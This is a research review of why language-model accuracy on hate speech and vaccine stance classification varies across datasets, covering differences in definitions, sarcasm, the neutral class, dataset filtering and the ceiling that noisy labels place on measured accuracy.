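Current models still label some offensive text as hateful, even when they do very well overall. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four models on HateCheck in September 2026: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Their balanced accuracy (macro recall) was between 0.953 and 0.966. All four misclassified the same 26 texts, when independent errors would have produced about 3 such overlaps. In 24 of them, the models labelled abuse of individuals or unprotected groups, such as "You are human garbage", as hateful. All four models apply a broader definition of hate speech than HateCheck does, so these errors reflect a difference in definition more than a failure to understand the text.

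Definitions also differ on who can be a target. Melis and colleagues collected one definition, from the organisers of a 2021 competition, that gives "all poor people are stupid" as an example of hate speech, but poverty isn't on HateCheck's list of protected characteristics. Learning from the Worst doesn't count attacks on men, white people or heterosexuals as hate, while HateBenchSet, a collection of texts written by language models, includes these groups as targets. A model that applies the same definition to every dataset can't match the labels in all of them.

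The mix of groups targeted in a dataset affects accuracy even when the definition of hate speech stays the same. Wang and Song used the 421 HateCheck templates that exist for all seven groups, so only the group's name changed between versions of a text. Hy4 missed hate against women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about the other six groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed it 4.4 points more often. When Hy4 missed hate against women, it often described the statement as personal dislike, though it called the same words about trans people hate speech. Adding HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, didn't reliably close the gap. Hy4 would therefore do worse on a dataset with a lot of misogyny than on one with little.

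### Do definitions in the prompt help?

If a model does badly because its definition of hate speech differs from the dataset's, giving it the dataset's definition should help. Melis and colleagues tested this by trying 18 definitions, including the dataset's own, with each combination of model and dataset.

Llama-3 did best without a definition of hate speech on two of the three datasets. On HateCheck, its macro-F1 was 84.8 with no definition, 80.1 with the best of the 18 definitions, and 76.7 with HateCheck's own definition. Definitions helped it only on Learning from the Worst, where the best one raised its score from 72.1 to 74.2.

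Mistral gained the most from being given a definition of hate speech, but only some definitions helped. Its score on Learning from the Worst rose from 56.1 to 62.2 when the definition listed protected attributes, described the harm hate speech does and mentioned that hate can be implicit. The same definition raised its score on HateCheck from 78.6 to 81.7. The datasets' own definitions lowered its score on all three datasets.

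Every definition improved Flan-T5's results, by up to 4 points. Some of the gain may come from more consistent answers. Flan-T5 gave the same answer in all three runs on only 58% of the texts from Learning from the Worst without a definition, and on 64% to 68% with one.

The clearest pattern is that mentioning implicit hate in the definition made Llama-3 flag more harmless texts and Mistral fewer. With no definition, Llama-3 was wrong on 47.6% of HateCheck's misleading harmless texts, which include counter-speech, reclaimed slurs and negated hate. With a definition saying that hate can be coded or ironic, this rose to 67.2%. Mistral's error rate on the same texts fell from 34.8% to 28.4%, and it also missed less hate. Llama-3 already flagged too much, and the reminder seems to have made it flag even more.

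Telling Mistral that attacks on a person's character or opinions are not hate speech reduced its errors on the misleading harmless texts to 23.3%. But it also raised the share of implicit and indirectly phrased hate that the model missed, from 18.8% to 27.1%.

No definition removed the differences between datasets, though. Mistral and Flan-T5 each had a best score on Learning from the Worst that was lower than their worst score on either of the other datasets. A definition's wording matters as well as its content. Melis and colleagues count the same elements in their basic definition as in Measuring Hate Speech's own, but Llama-3 scored 70.7 with the basic definition and 74.2 with the dataset's own.

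### Counter-speech that quotes hate

In the error table, Llama-3 did worst on HateCheck texts that quote hateful language in order to condemn it, such as a speaker saying that statements calling some group scum are deeply hurtful. It marked 93.75% of these texts as hate speech. It also got 80.5% wrong when the speaker objected to hate without quoting it.

Older detectors also struggled with texts that quote hate speech. Two BERT models that Röttger and colleagues tested in 2020 classified only 26.6% and 32.9% of these texts correctly. A fine-tuned classifier may learn to associate certain words with hate, and Melis and colleagues suspect that language models still rely on particular words or sentence structures. Another possible reason is that none of the 18 definitions Melis and colleagues used mentions quotation, and the only exception they tested was for attacks on someone's character,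 ideas or opinions. The models therefore had no instruction on whether repeating a hateful phrase counts as hate speech.

Newer models are far less likely to mislabel a text as hateful because it quotes a hateful phrase. In Wang and Song's test, MiniMax M3.1 Flash still got 27 of the 173 quoting texts wrong (16%). Its explanations correctly described the phrase as a quotation, so the errors came from applying a stricter rule than HateCheck's, not from misreading the sentence.

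How much these errors lower accuracy depends on the dataset. Texts that quote hate speech make up less than 5% of HateCheck, so a model that misclassifies nearly all of them loses only about 4 points of accuracy. A researcher who studies campaigns against racism might have a collection full of such posts, and the same model would be close to useless on it.

### Implicit hate

A text can be hateful without a slur, a threat or any openly hostile word. HateCheck tests this with short, fairly obvious statements, such as saying that a group belongs in a zoo. Llama-3 missed 4.6% of them and Mistral missed 42.5%. Real posts can be much harder to judge.

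In *Is ChatGPT better than Human Annotators?*, an early test on real posts, Huang, Kwak and An (2023) gave the January 2023 version of ChatGPT 795 tweets that annotators had labelled as implicitly hateful, and asked it three times whether each one was. Based on the average of the three answers, ChatGPT classed 636 as hateful, 146 as not hateful and 13 as uncertain. The 80% it classed as hateful is its recall, though people often cite it as agreement with humans. All 795 tweets had the same reference label, so a program that always answered "yes" would have agreed with the annotators 100% of the time. The study did not measure how often ChatGPT would flag harmless tweets.

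One of the tweets asked whether identitarianism had a better future than the "alt-right" label and mentioned a white supremacist group. ChatGPT gave three different answers, calling the tweet unclear, hateful and not hateful. The tweet can be read as a political question or as promotion, and a reader would have to know the group to see the second meaning.

Huang and colleagues showed crowd workers the 159 tweets on which ChatGPT disagreed with the labels, scoring "hateful" as 1 and "not hateful" as −1. The average was −0.41, so the workers leaned towards ChatGPT's view. When the workers also saw the original annotators' explanation of what the tweet implied, the average rose to 0.29. With ChatGPT's explanation it fell to −0.52. The workers' judgments changed with the explanation they read, and a dataset's labels for implicit hate will likewise depend on how much background its annotators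 had.

Datasets also differ in how much of their hate is implicit. In the last three rounds of Learning from the Worst, about 23% of the hateful texts were "animosity", which Vidgen and colleagues define as implicit or subtle abuse. People tended to disagree more about animosity than about other kinds of hate.

### Larger models on four datasets

Melis and colleagues' three models are all small, and larger ones might vary less. Zhang and colleagues, who built a synthetic training set for hate speech detectors, also ran general models on four existing datasets for comparison: HateXplain (posts from Twitter and Gab), Davidson and colleagues' tweet dataset, Measuring Hate Speech and HateBenchSet. The table shows F1 for the hateful class, in percent, with models ordered by HateXplain score.

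| Model | HateXplain | Davidson's tweets | Measuring Hate Speech | HateBenchSet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 75.4 | 80.2 | 72.2 | 87.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 79.1 | 83.9 | 72.3 | 89.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79.3 | 80.4 | 70.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 65.8 | 89.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.8 | 81.5 | 68.8 | 88.8 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 83.6 | 77.8 | 62.1 | 88.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.4 | 82.5 | 68.5 | 87.8 |
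| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5 | 69.9 | 48.0 | 87.1 |

Claude Opus 4.6's scores still vary by 23 points across datasets, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by nearly 40. Zhang and colleagues didn't equalise the class balance, so scores on different datasets are not directly comparable. That may be why Measuring Hate Speech looks so much harder in their results than in Melis and colleagues' samples.

Class balance can't explain the differences within a column, however, because every model saw the same texts. The models that do best on HateXplain tend to do worst on Measuring Hate Speech. The rank correlation between these two columns is about −0.86. (A ninth model, Mistral-Small-24B, was weak on nearly everything and doesn't fit the pattern.)

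This would happen if some models flag posts as hateful more readily than others. On HateXplain, the typical error is a false alarm. When Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on that dataset with a one-sentence definition, it caught 97.9% of the hateful posts, but only 62.3% of the posts it flagged were hateful. These figures and its accuracy imply that it flagged about 45% of the posts that annotators had labelled normal. A model that flagged posts less readily would do better on HateXplain but might do worse on a dataset that labels milder comments as hateful. Zhang and colleagues don't report precision and recall for Measuring Hate Speech, so this explanation is likely but not certain.

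### Does safety training cause over-flagging?

Companies train their chatbots to avoid harmful content, which could plausibly make the models too quick to see hate or make them refuse to label it. The best evidence on whether models are too quick to see hate is in *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026). Sachdeva and Boudol had nine recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answer the ten questions of Measuring Hate Speech, then used the equation above to place them on the human raters' severity scale. All nine flagged hate speech more readily than the median human rater.

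Over-flagging is strongest on the hate speech label itself. All nine models applied it more readily than their answers to the other questions would predict. They were generally less ready than expected to label comments as dehumanising or as calling for violence or genocide. Based on examples, Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that models interpret the severe questions literally and apply the overall label broadly. That fits Wang and Song's results, in which models labelled abuse of individuals as hateful.

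More capable models tend to flag less text as hate speech. Across 33 models, severity had a correlation of 0.52 with a general index of capability. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest changes in training, the spread of reasoning models and better judgement as possible causes, but they didn't test any of them. Showing that safety training is responsible would require comparing the same model before and after it, which neither they nor Zhang and colleagues did.

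Refusals were a problem in earlier studies. Mistral refused so often that Melis and colleagues had to use software that forced it to give one of the allowed answers. Kumarage and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and other models in 2023, and counted replies that warned about offensive content as "hate". About 69% of HateCheck is hateful, so this rule would be right for about that share of refusals even if the models refused at random.

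Models may refuse other tasks that involve hate speech. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to rewrite hateful texts in a harmless form. The models disproportionately refused texts that were more toxic or that attacked people for their nationality, religion or politics. Classifying hateful text is a different request, though, and when Zhang and colleagues looked for refusals there, they found that only 0.1% of Claude Opus 4.6's replies and 0.025% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's were unusable.

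Zhang and colleagues found that language models did badly on newer kinds of hate, such as abuse connected with vaccines, masks and the 2021 Capitol riot. The models gave valid answers but missed most of the hate. The paper puts Gemini 2.5 Flash's recall at 5% for vaccine-related hate and 3% for mask-related hate. These figures are too low to fit the F1 scores reported for the same model (42.3 and 28.2), so its exact recall is in doubt. Still, most of the models tested scored far lower on these topics than on anti-Asian hate. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored 81.9 on anti-Asian hate and 34.5 on vaccine-related hate. A model that flags too much on one dataset can therefore miss hate on another.

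## What makes vaccine stance hard to classify?

A post about vaccines can be hateful whether its writer supports or opposes vaccination. An invented post might read, "People who won't get a free jab are selfish idiots." Its sentiment, or overall emotional tone, is negative, but its stance towards vaccination is positive because the writer is angry at those who refuse. If the stance target were instead people who decline vaccines, the stance would be negative too.

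### Tone is a poor guide

Vaccine stance is hard to classify partly because a message's tone often does not match its stance. Espinosa and Salathé (2024), in *Use of large language models as a scalable approach*, give the example of someone who is angry at not having been vaccinated yet. Praschk, Fischill-Neudeck and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, cite a survey of stance research in which only about 35% of tweets in favour of their target also had a positive tone.

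Espinosa and Salathé ran VADER, which scores tone using a dictionary of emotional words and some rules, on tweets about vaccination. It matched their experts' stance labels more often than some language models did, including the small Llama 3 (8B) with most prompts. This is weak evidence that tone can stand in for stance, because about three quarters of the tweets were neutral and VADER put most tweets in the neutral range. It missed many of the tweets that took a side.

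Sarcasm causes the same problem, because the writer means the opposite of the literal words. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Sentiment Analysis and Hesitancy Analysis*, Annan, Eiden and colleagues (2025) tested four models on posts from X, Reddit and YouTube about the HPV (human papillomavirus) vaccine, the MMR (measles, mumps and rubella) vaccine and vaccines in general. They call the task sentiment analysis, but their codebook defines "positive" as a favourable opinion or experience of vaccines, so the task is much closer to stance classification.

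Annan and colleagues illustrate the errors with made-up posts to protect users' privacy. One sarcastically urges people to skip the polio vaccine and trust herd immunity, since a few thousand dead children are just the price of freedom. GPT-4 correctly classified the post as pro-vaccine, while GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet classified it as negative. All four models misclassified a post mocking people who refuse masks but would try odd natural remedies before a vaccine. These examples don't show how common such errors are, but Praschk and colleagues also list sarcasm among the recurring failures of two newer models, OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

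### Against the vaccine or against the mandate?

Some errors come from judging the wrong target. Another of Annan and colleagues' made-up posts praises the measles vaccine and calls the COVID-19 vaccine ineffective. The reference label is positive because the target is MMR vaccination, but GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 answered "negative", which would be the right label for COVID-19 vaccines.

Posts about vaccine mandates are harder to classify because researchers disagree about whether opposing mandates counts as opposing vaccines. Suppose someone writes, "I've had all my shots, but nobody should lose their job over this." Praschk and colleagues treat it as a mistake when a model takes criticism of political decisions for opposition to the vaccine, but *Auditing the impact of social media's policy shift on anti-vaccine discourse* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines "anti-vaccine" to include opposition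 to mandatory vaccination. A model can't label this post correctly by both standards.

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o label tweets using their broad definition and checked the method on CAVES, a set of 1,977 tweets about COVID-19 vaccines labelled by experts. GPT-4o's F1 for the anti-vaccine class was 0.883, with a precision of 0.951 and a recall of 0.824. The prompt included examples, so this is not a zero-shot result. Li and colleagues also took their list of anti-vaccine themes from the CAVES team, and that list includes opposition to mandates, so the benchmark probably shares their broad definition. We can therefore infer little from the score about whether GPT-4o can distinguish opposition to vaccines from opposition to mandates.

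If a model counts every critic of vaccine mandates as an opponent of vaccination, a health agency that uses it to estimate how many people will refuse a vaccine will get too high a number.

### The neutral class

Two studies found that models have the most trouble with neutral posts. The table shows their zero-shot F1 for each class.

| Study | Model | Anti | Neutral | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
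| Praschk and colleagues | o4-mini | 0.865 | 0.779 | 0.816 |
| Praschk and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.851 | 0.761 | 0.787 |
| Annan and colleagues | GPT-4 | 0.932 | 0.901 | 0.930 |
| Annan and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.801 | 0.690 | 0.820 |
| Annan and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 0.753 | 0.633 | 0.781 |
| Annan and colleagues | Llama 2 | 0.641 | 0.140 | 0.421 |

In *The shifting landscape of vaccine discourse*, Gyawali, Caragea and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.3 (70B) on 500 hand-labelled posts. The model recognised only 23% of the neutral posts, and its macro-F1 was 0.62.

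Espinosa and Salathé report the opposite, with F1 generally highest for neutral tweets. But 74% of their tweets were neutral, so a model that always answered "neutral" would score an F1 of 0.85 on that class.

When a model misclassifies a neutral tweet, it usually finds an opinion where the annotators saw none. When Praschk and colleagues set o4-mini to reason at length, it called 247 of the 1,123 neutral tweets positive and 115 negative. They found that the model often used the extra reasoning to read an endorsement into a plain factual statement. Accuracy was 0.819 with little reasoning and 0.810 with a lot, but they ran each setting only once, so the difference may be due to chance.

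These errors distort the measure of public opinion. Annotators marked 37% of the tweets neutral, 33% positive and 30% negative. Judging from its precision and recall, o4-mini at its best setting marked about 30% neutral, 37% positive and 33% negative. Its ratio of supporters to opponents was almost exactly right, but it made the public look more opinionated than it was.

Vaccine stance is hard to classify partly because the "neutral" label covers news, questions, posts by people who are undecided or have mixed feelings, and posts that are unclear. Codebooks also define the label differently. Espinosa and Salathé told crowd workers to mark news as neutral, while Annan and colleagues counted a post that shares positive news about vaccines as positive. A headline about a successful vaccine trial could therefore get a different label in each study. Li and colleagues added a fourth label for posts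 that express no stance or are not about vaccines.

Even people who work together disagree about which tweets are neutral. Espinosa and Salathé had four experts from one laboratory classify the same 1,000 tweets. One marked 36.4% of them neutral, and the others marked 45.8%, 79.6% and 87.2%. The experts split two against two on 214 tweets, and 74% of those splits were between neutral and positive.

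### Posts without their context

A reply such as "This is exactly why I'm not getting it" is easy to classify beneath a story about vaccine side effects, but without the story, a reader can't tell what "it" refers to. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o each quote tweet, which adds a comment to someone else's tweet, together with the tweet it quotes. They assumed that someone who retweets without comment shares the original author's stance.

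Cleaning often removes context from datasets. Gyawali and colleagues gathered 129 million posts about vaccines, reduced them to 18.7 million, and removed links, emoticons and the names of other users. *MoPrO-SD* (Sabbaghan, Gyawali and colleagues, 2026) drew on this corpus for a new test set called VaccineStance. The cleaning would remove an eye-rolling face, which is sometimes the only sign that a post is sarcastic. When annotators see the same stripped text as the model, the task becomes more ambiguous for both.

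A model is at a disadvantage when the annotators could see context that it can't. *Assessment of the Cultural Nuances in COVID-19 Vaccine Uptake* (2026) describes this problem in Facebook posts from a Texas county. Some posts commented on an article about the vaccine without mentioning the vaccine, and the annotators could see which article it was. GPT-4 identified such posts more accurately when it was also given the titles and descriptions of the linked pages. With that information, it judged whether a post was about the vaccine with 99% accuracy in English and 96% in Spanish. The study tested this only for relevance, but stance is likely to depend on the linked article at least as much.

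### Scores on five datasets

The difficulties above vary between datasets, and so do the scores. In *Optimizing Social Media Annotation of HPV Vaccine Skepticism and Misinformation*, Sun, Pendyala and colleagues (2024) added a test on HPV tweets from 2023. The table compares zero-shot results from five studies that each used three classes. The macro-F1 scores for Annan and colleagues are averages of their F1 scores for each class.

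| Study | Vaccine | Classes | How texts were selected | Model | Metric | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espinosa and Salathé | Any | 3 (74% neutral) | Random tweets, kept if at least 3 of 4 experts agreed | GPT-4 | Accuracy | Below 0.74 with one prompt, above it with another |
| Sun and colleagues | HPV | 3 (8% neutral) | Random tweets, kept if all 3 annotators agreed | GPT-4o-mini; Mixtral 8x7B | Macro-F1 | 0.85 to 0.86; 0.64 to 0.69 |
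| Annan and colleagues | HPV, MMR, any | 3 (26% neutral) | Equal numbers for each platform and vaccine | GPT-4; Claude 3 Sonnet; GPT-3.5; Llama 2 | Macro-F1 | 0.92; 0.77; 0.72; 0.40 |
| Praschk and colleagues | COVID-19 | 3 (37% neutral) | Older dataset, minus the 30% of tweets no longer online | o4-mini; Gemini 2.5 Flash | Macro-F1 | 0.82; 0.80 |
| Sabbaghan and colleagues | Any | 3 (35% neutral) | Tweets that Llama 3.3 had judged relevant | Llama 3.3 70B (best of five); Gemma 3 27B (worst) | Macro-F1 | 0.60; 0.38 |

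In Espinosa and Salathé's study, a program that always answers "neutral" would score 0.74. GPT-4 scored below that with the barest prompt and above it when the prompt also asked for an explanation. Almost every other combination of model and prompt they tried scored below 0.74, including those with examples in the prompt.

Annan and colleagues' results need some care. The F1 of 0.85 in their abstract matches GPT-4's score on another task, which was to detect a lack of confidence in vaccines. They also give GPT-4 an accuracy of 0.929 on posts from X, and Llama 2 an accuracy of 0.729. These figures are very close to the average of three separate accuracies, one for each class. Such an average flatters a model. If it calls a pro-vaccine post "anti", that counts as an error for "pro" and for "anti", but as a correct answer for "neutral". With an ordinary error rate of $e$, the average comes to

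$$1 - \frac{2e}{3}$$

so 0.929 corresponds to an ordinary accuracy of about 0.89, and Llama 2's 0.729 to about 0.59.

GPT-4's macro-F1 of 0.92 is still far above anything Sabbaghan and colleagues found, and the prompt probably explains much of the gap. Annan and colleagues gave the models the same definitions as their annotators, compared several versions of the prompt on part of the dataset and kept the one that worked best. Sabbaghan and colleagues started from a general prompt with a gap for the target's name. It includes an instruction to consider implied stances, but then defines "favor" as open support or the use of favourable language. A model that follows the definition closely could miss an ironic supporter and count a cheerful news item as support.

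Each model then analysed its errors on labelled tweets and rewrote the prompt part by part. Gemma 3's macro-F1 on VaccineStance rose from 0.38 to 0.66, and Mistral Small's rose from 0.56 to 0.69, the highest score any method reached. Llama 3.3's fell from 0.60 to 0.59. These prompts are no longer zero-shot, because labelled examples shaped them. But the models themselves did not change, so at least for Gemma and Mistral, much of the original shortfall came from missing information about how the annotators separated the categories. Some difficulty remained, although the three annotators had agreed fairly well (a multi-annotator kappa of 0.778).

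Sun and colleagues' results also differ from those of Mu and colleagues, whose fine-tuned BERT beat GPT-3.5 on vaccine stance by about eight points. On the HPV tweets, the best fine-tuned model had a macro-F1 of 0.81, lower than GPT-4o-mini with no examples. The fine-tuned model was trained on only 378 tweets, about 31 of them neutral.

The models in the table all predate 2026. Praschk and colleagues published their study in August 2026 but ran the models in spring 2025, and the five models that Sabbaghan and colleagues tested came out in 2024 and 2025. Newer models may do better, though on the general stance task that Ibrahim and Zaki reran, the best model of 2026 scored no higher than the best of 2023.

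### Which tweets get into the test

Neutral tweets make up between 8% and 74% of these datasets, and that difference alone can change accuracy substantially. At its best setting, o4-mini correctly classified 91% of anti-vaccine tweets, 86% of pro-vaccine ones and 71% of neutral ones. If these rates held on other datasets, its accuracy would be about 87% with the class mix in Sun and colleagues' data. With the mix in Espinosa and Salathé's, it would be about 75%, barely better than always answering "neutral".

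A random sample of tweets that mention vaccines will probably be mostly neutral, as Espinosa and Salathé's was. Sun and colleagues also started from a random sample, but of tweets about one vaccine, and to reduce ambivalence they discarded every tweet on which their three annotators disagreed. This cut the set from 1,050 tweets to 756, with 367 in favour, 327 against and only 62 neutral or unclear. The filter probably removed a large share of the neutral tweets, since people often disagree about whether a post takes a side, but Sun and colleagues don't report the mix before filtering.

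Espinosa and Salathé's data include tweets that such a filter would remove. For the 214 tweets on which their experts split evenly, they picked one of the two labels at random as the reference, so even a model that always chose one of the experts' two labels would match the reference only about half the time. The best result on these tweets was 0.52, from GPT-4 with examples in the prompt, and the worst was 0.22, from Llama 3 (8B).

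Suppose a model is right on 80% of the 756 agreed tweets and 50% of the 214 split ones. Its accuracy over both groups is 73%, so dropping the split tweets raises its score by nearly seven points without any change in the model. The gain is larger if researchers keep only the tweets on which all four experts agreed. There were only about 280 of these among the 1,000 tweets, and every method did better on them than on the wider set.

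Filtering in this way doesn't guarantee a high score, however. In *GPT-4 as an X data annotator*, Liyanage, Gokani and Mago (2024) kept only the 355 of 750 tweets about legalising abortion on which three trained annotators fully agreed. Given no examples in the prompt, GPT-4 still gave a different label on 25% of the tweets they had it relabel, and on 46% of those in favour of legal abortion.

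## How much of the variation comes from texts on which people disagree?

The same model will score differently on two tasks, even if it reads both equally well, when one contains many texts that divide people and the other contains few. Espinosa and Salathé's experts, for example, split two against two on 214 vaccine tweets. Arithmetic partly determines how large the difference in scores can be.

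### The label-noise ceiling

Suppose for now that a task has two classes and every text has one correct label. Let $a$ be the share of texts that the model labels correctly (its true accuracy) and $r$ the share of reference labels that are correct. Assume also that the two kinds of error are independent, so the model is equally likely to mislabel a text whether or not the annotators got it wrong.

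The model matches the reference label in two situations. Both can be right, which happens on a share $ar$ of the texts, or both can be wrong, which happens on a share $(1-a)(1-r)$. With only two classes, two wrong answers are always the same answer. The measured accuracy is therefore

$$M = ar + (1-a)(1-r)$$

With $a = 0.90$ and $r = 0.85$, this gives $0.765 + 0.015 = 0.78$, so a model that is right on 90% of texts appears to be right on 78%. A perfect model, with $a = 1$, scores 0.85, which is the label-noise ceiling for this task. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for any number of classes, the best accuracy a classifier can reach against noisy labels is one minus the share of wrong labels. The proof requires that label errors depend only on a text's true class, and that the correct label is still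 the most common one within each class. The result applies to accuracy over an unlimited supply of texts, so a model can score above the ceiling by chance on a small test set.

Noise also shrinks the measured differences between models. The formula rearranges to $M = (1-r) + (2r-1)a$, so with $r = 0.85$ each point of true accuracy adds only 0.7 points to the score.

$r$ can differ between tasks. A model with a true accuracy of 0.90 would score 0.86 on a task where 95% of the reference labels are correct and 0.70 on one where 75% are. This 16-point gap comes entirely from the labels and is about half the gap that Mu and colleagues found between complaints and rumour stance.

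Nobody can observe $r$ directly, but agreement between annotators gives a clue. Two annotators who are each right 85% of the time, with independent errors, agree on $0.85^2 + 0.15^2$ of the texts, or 74.5%. People often treat this agreement rate as the most a model can achieve. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, ran simulations in which models beat it, even with noisy annotators. By the formula, the model with a true accuracy of 0.90 matches each annotator on 78% of texts, more than the 74.5% on which the annotators match each other. Any model that is more accurate than the annotators will also match them more often than they match each other.

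Combining labels raises the ceiling on measured accuracy. A majority vote of three such annotators is right on about 94% of texts, compared with 85% for one annotator, as long as their errors are independent.

That condition fails if some texts have no single correct label. Suppose that 30% of the texts fit both classes equally well under the codebook, so their reference labels are in effect coin tosses, and that the labels on the other 70% are all correct. A model that is right on 90% of the clear texts scores $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.5$, which is 0.78 again. Because 30% coin tosses always produce the same score as 15% wrong labels scattered at random, you can't distinguish the two cases from the overall score. But careless mistakes spread mismatches over the whole test set, while ambiguity concentrates them on the texts that people also disagree about.

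### When the model and the annotators make the same mistakes

Independence fails in another way if the model and the annotators tend to be wrong about the same texts. Let $q$ be the share of texts that both get wrong. Both are then right on a share $a + r - 1 + q$, so with two classes

$$M = a + r - 1 + 2q$$

With $a = 0.90$ and $r = 0.85$ as before, $q$ can lie anywhere between 0 and 0.10, and the score between 0.75 and 0.95. At the upper end, the annotators have made every mistake that the model makes, and the model scores ten points more than a perfect one would. A model that copied all the annotators' mistakes and made none of its own would score 100% while being right on 85% of texts. A classifier can therefore score above the label-noise ceiling if it makes enough of the same mistakes as the annotators.

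Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024), in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, give a version for $K$ classes. In the symbols used here, it is

$$M = ar + \frac{(1-a)(1-r)}{K-1} + J$$

if annotators who err are equally likely to pick each of the wrong classes. The last term, $J$, is the extra agreement (or, if negative, the missing agreement) that arises because the model and the annotators choose the same label more or less often than independence predicts. In the example above, $J$ could be as high as 0.17.

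Cheng and colleagues expect $J$ to be a bigger problem with labels from crowd workers than with labels from experts. Experts fall back on unwritten rules when the guidelines leave something open. Crowd workers and models have only the written guidelines, so they may make the same mistakes. A model could therefore score better on a crowd-labelled task than on an expert-labelled one because it shares the crowd workers' errors. The experts in their tests also agreed with one another more than the crowd workers did, by 0.1 to 0.4 on an agreement scale like kappa.

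### Where the mismatches fall

Nakamura, Tan and Yean studied 14 political science tasks to find out whether models and people have trouble with the same texts. Thirteen of the tasks come from articles published in three leading political science journals between 2018 and 2025. They added a study of climate change as a security issue because the concept is hard to define and probably rare in training data. From each study they took one concept and 100 randomly drawn texts, and the task was always to decide whether the concept was present.

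The three coders were the researchers, doctoral students who worked alone and without training so that they had only the information the models had. Thirteen models, from Mistral 7B (2024) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026), got the same codebooks. The table gives the three coders' agreement on each task. The last column can be calculated from the one before it, because when the coders split two to one on a text, only one of the three pairs of coders agrees.

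| Concept | Krippendorff's alpha | Average agreement between two coders | Texts out of 100 on which the coders split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning | 0.87 | 98.7% | 2 |
| Taxes | 0.75 | 93.3% | 10 |
| Fiscal policy | 0.73 | 88.0% | 18 |
| Finance | 0.64 | 86.0% | 21 |
| Moral rhetoric | 0.46 | 84.7% | 23 |
| Climate security | 0.43 | 87.3% | 19 |
| Gun control | 0.41 | 72.0% | 42 |
| Western dysfunction | 0.39 | 88.7% | 17 |
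| Fund allocation | 0.38 | 85.3% | 22 |
| Commercial issues | 0.37 | 90.0% | 15 |
| Art of rulership | 0.36 | 75.3% | 37 |
| Adversary's domestic politics | 0.27 | 64.0% | 54 |
| Smoking ban enforcement | 0.22 | 70.0% | 45 |
| Emotive rhetoric | −0.02 | 53.3% | 70 |

Nakamura and colleagues divided the tasks by whether the coders' alpha with each other was above or below 0.4. In the seven tasks above 0.4, the coders' average alpha was 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B had an average alpha with the coders between 0.47 and 0.64. In the seven below, the coders' average alpha was 0.28, and the models' averages were between 0.29 and 0.44. So models agreed less with people on the tasks where people agreed less with each other, but on those tasks the models agreed with the coders at least as much as the coders agreed with each other.

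Some of this pattern is automatic, because a coder whose labels are erratic will agree less with everyone, models included. A more telling test is whether the models' mismatches are concentrated in particular texts. Nakamura and colleagues tested this by holding out one coder at a time and sorting the texts by whether the other two agreed. In the more reliable group, the models matched the held-out coder on about 89% of texts where the other two agreed and on 66% where they disagreed. In the less reliable group, the figures were 81% and 65%.

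With two labels and three coders, the held-out coder must side with one of the other two when they disagree. The 66% is therefore the share of split texts on which the models chose the majority's label, a little better than chance. The "agreed" texts include some on which the held-out coder was the lone dissenter. On texts where all three coders agreed, the models matched them roughly 93% of the time in the more reliable group and 90% in the less reliable one.

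By a rough estimate, about two thirds of the accuracy gap between the two groups comes from the less reliable group having more contested texts. Over all texts, the models matched a single coder about 86% of the time in the more reliable group and 77% in the other, a gap of nine points. The coders split on 19% of the texts in the first group and 37% in the second. If the second group had also had 19% contested texts, and nothing else had changed, the models would have matched a single coder about 83% of the time, which would close six of the nine points.

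The calculation is approximate because it pools seven tasks in each group. It also attributes every disagreement between coders to the text, though some may come from a coder misreading a sentence. Both groups contain fairly similar two-class tasks, which limits the other causes of variation. Disagreement would probably explain a smaller share of the variation between tasks as different as detecting complaints and sorting rumour replies into four classes.

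The models also disagreed with each other more on texts that split people. Nakamura and colleagues measured this with $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of the 13 models that answered "yes". This measure is 0 when all models agree and 0.5 when they divide evenly. In the more reliable group, it averaged 0.075 on unanimous texts and 0.250 on split ones, which is about the value when two of the 13 models dissent. Most models were also more likely to change their answer on split texts when the researchers slightly altered the prompt.

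Crowd workers also disagreed more on the texts that divided the models. The researchers recruited 165 Americans online and gave each of them 20 texts from one task, 10 on which the models had agreed most and 10 on which they had agreed least. The workers' disagreement, on the same scale, was 0.14 higher on the second group. But the workers agreed with the three coders less than the models did, on both reliable and unreliable tasks, so a good deal of their disagreement did not come from the texts.

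*Comparing LLM Text Annotation Skills* (2025) reports a similar pattern outside political science. On social media posts about human rights violations, both GPT-4 and Llama 3 lost precision where the human annotators had disagreed and someone had to settle the label. GPT-4's accuracy fell less than Llama 3's. *Rethinking stance detection* (2025), a review, describes a comparison of models with human annotators on stance, in which the models tended to do poorly on the cases that people found hard.

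This evidence doesn't show whether the contested texts are ambiguous, with two defensible labels, or just difficult, with one right answer that tired people and language models both tend to miss. The best evidence for ambiguity comes from an experiment with the task about an adversary's domestic politics, where the coders had disagreed on 54 texts. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote its codebook with clearer definitions, explicit rules for what to include and exclude, and advice on mixed cases. When the coders and models labelled the same texts again, the coders' alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached alphas of 0.54 to 0.64 with the coders.

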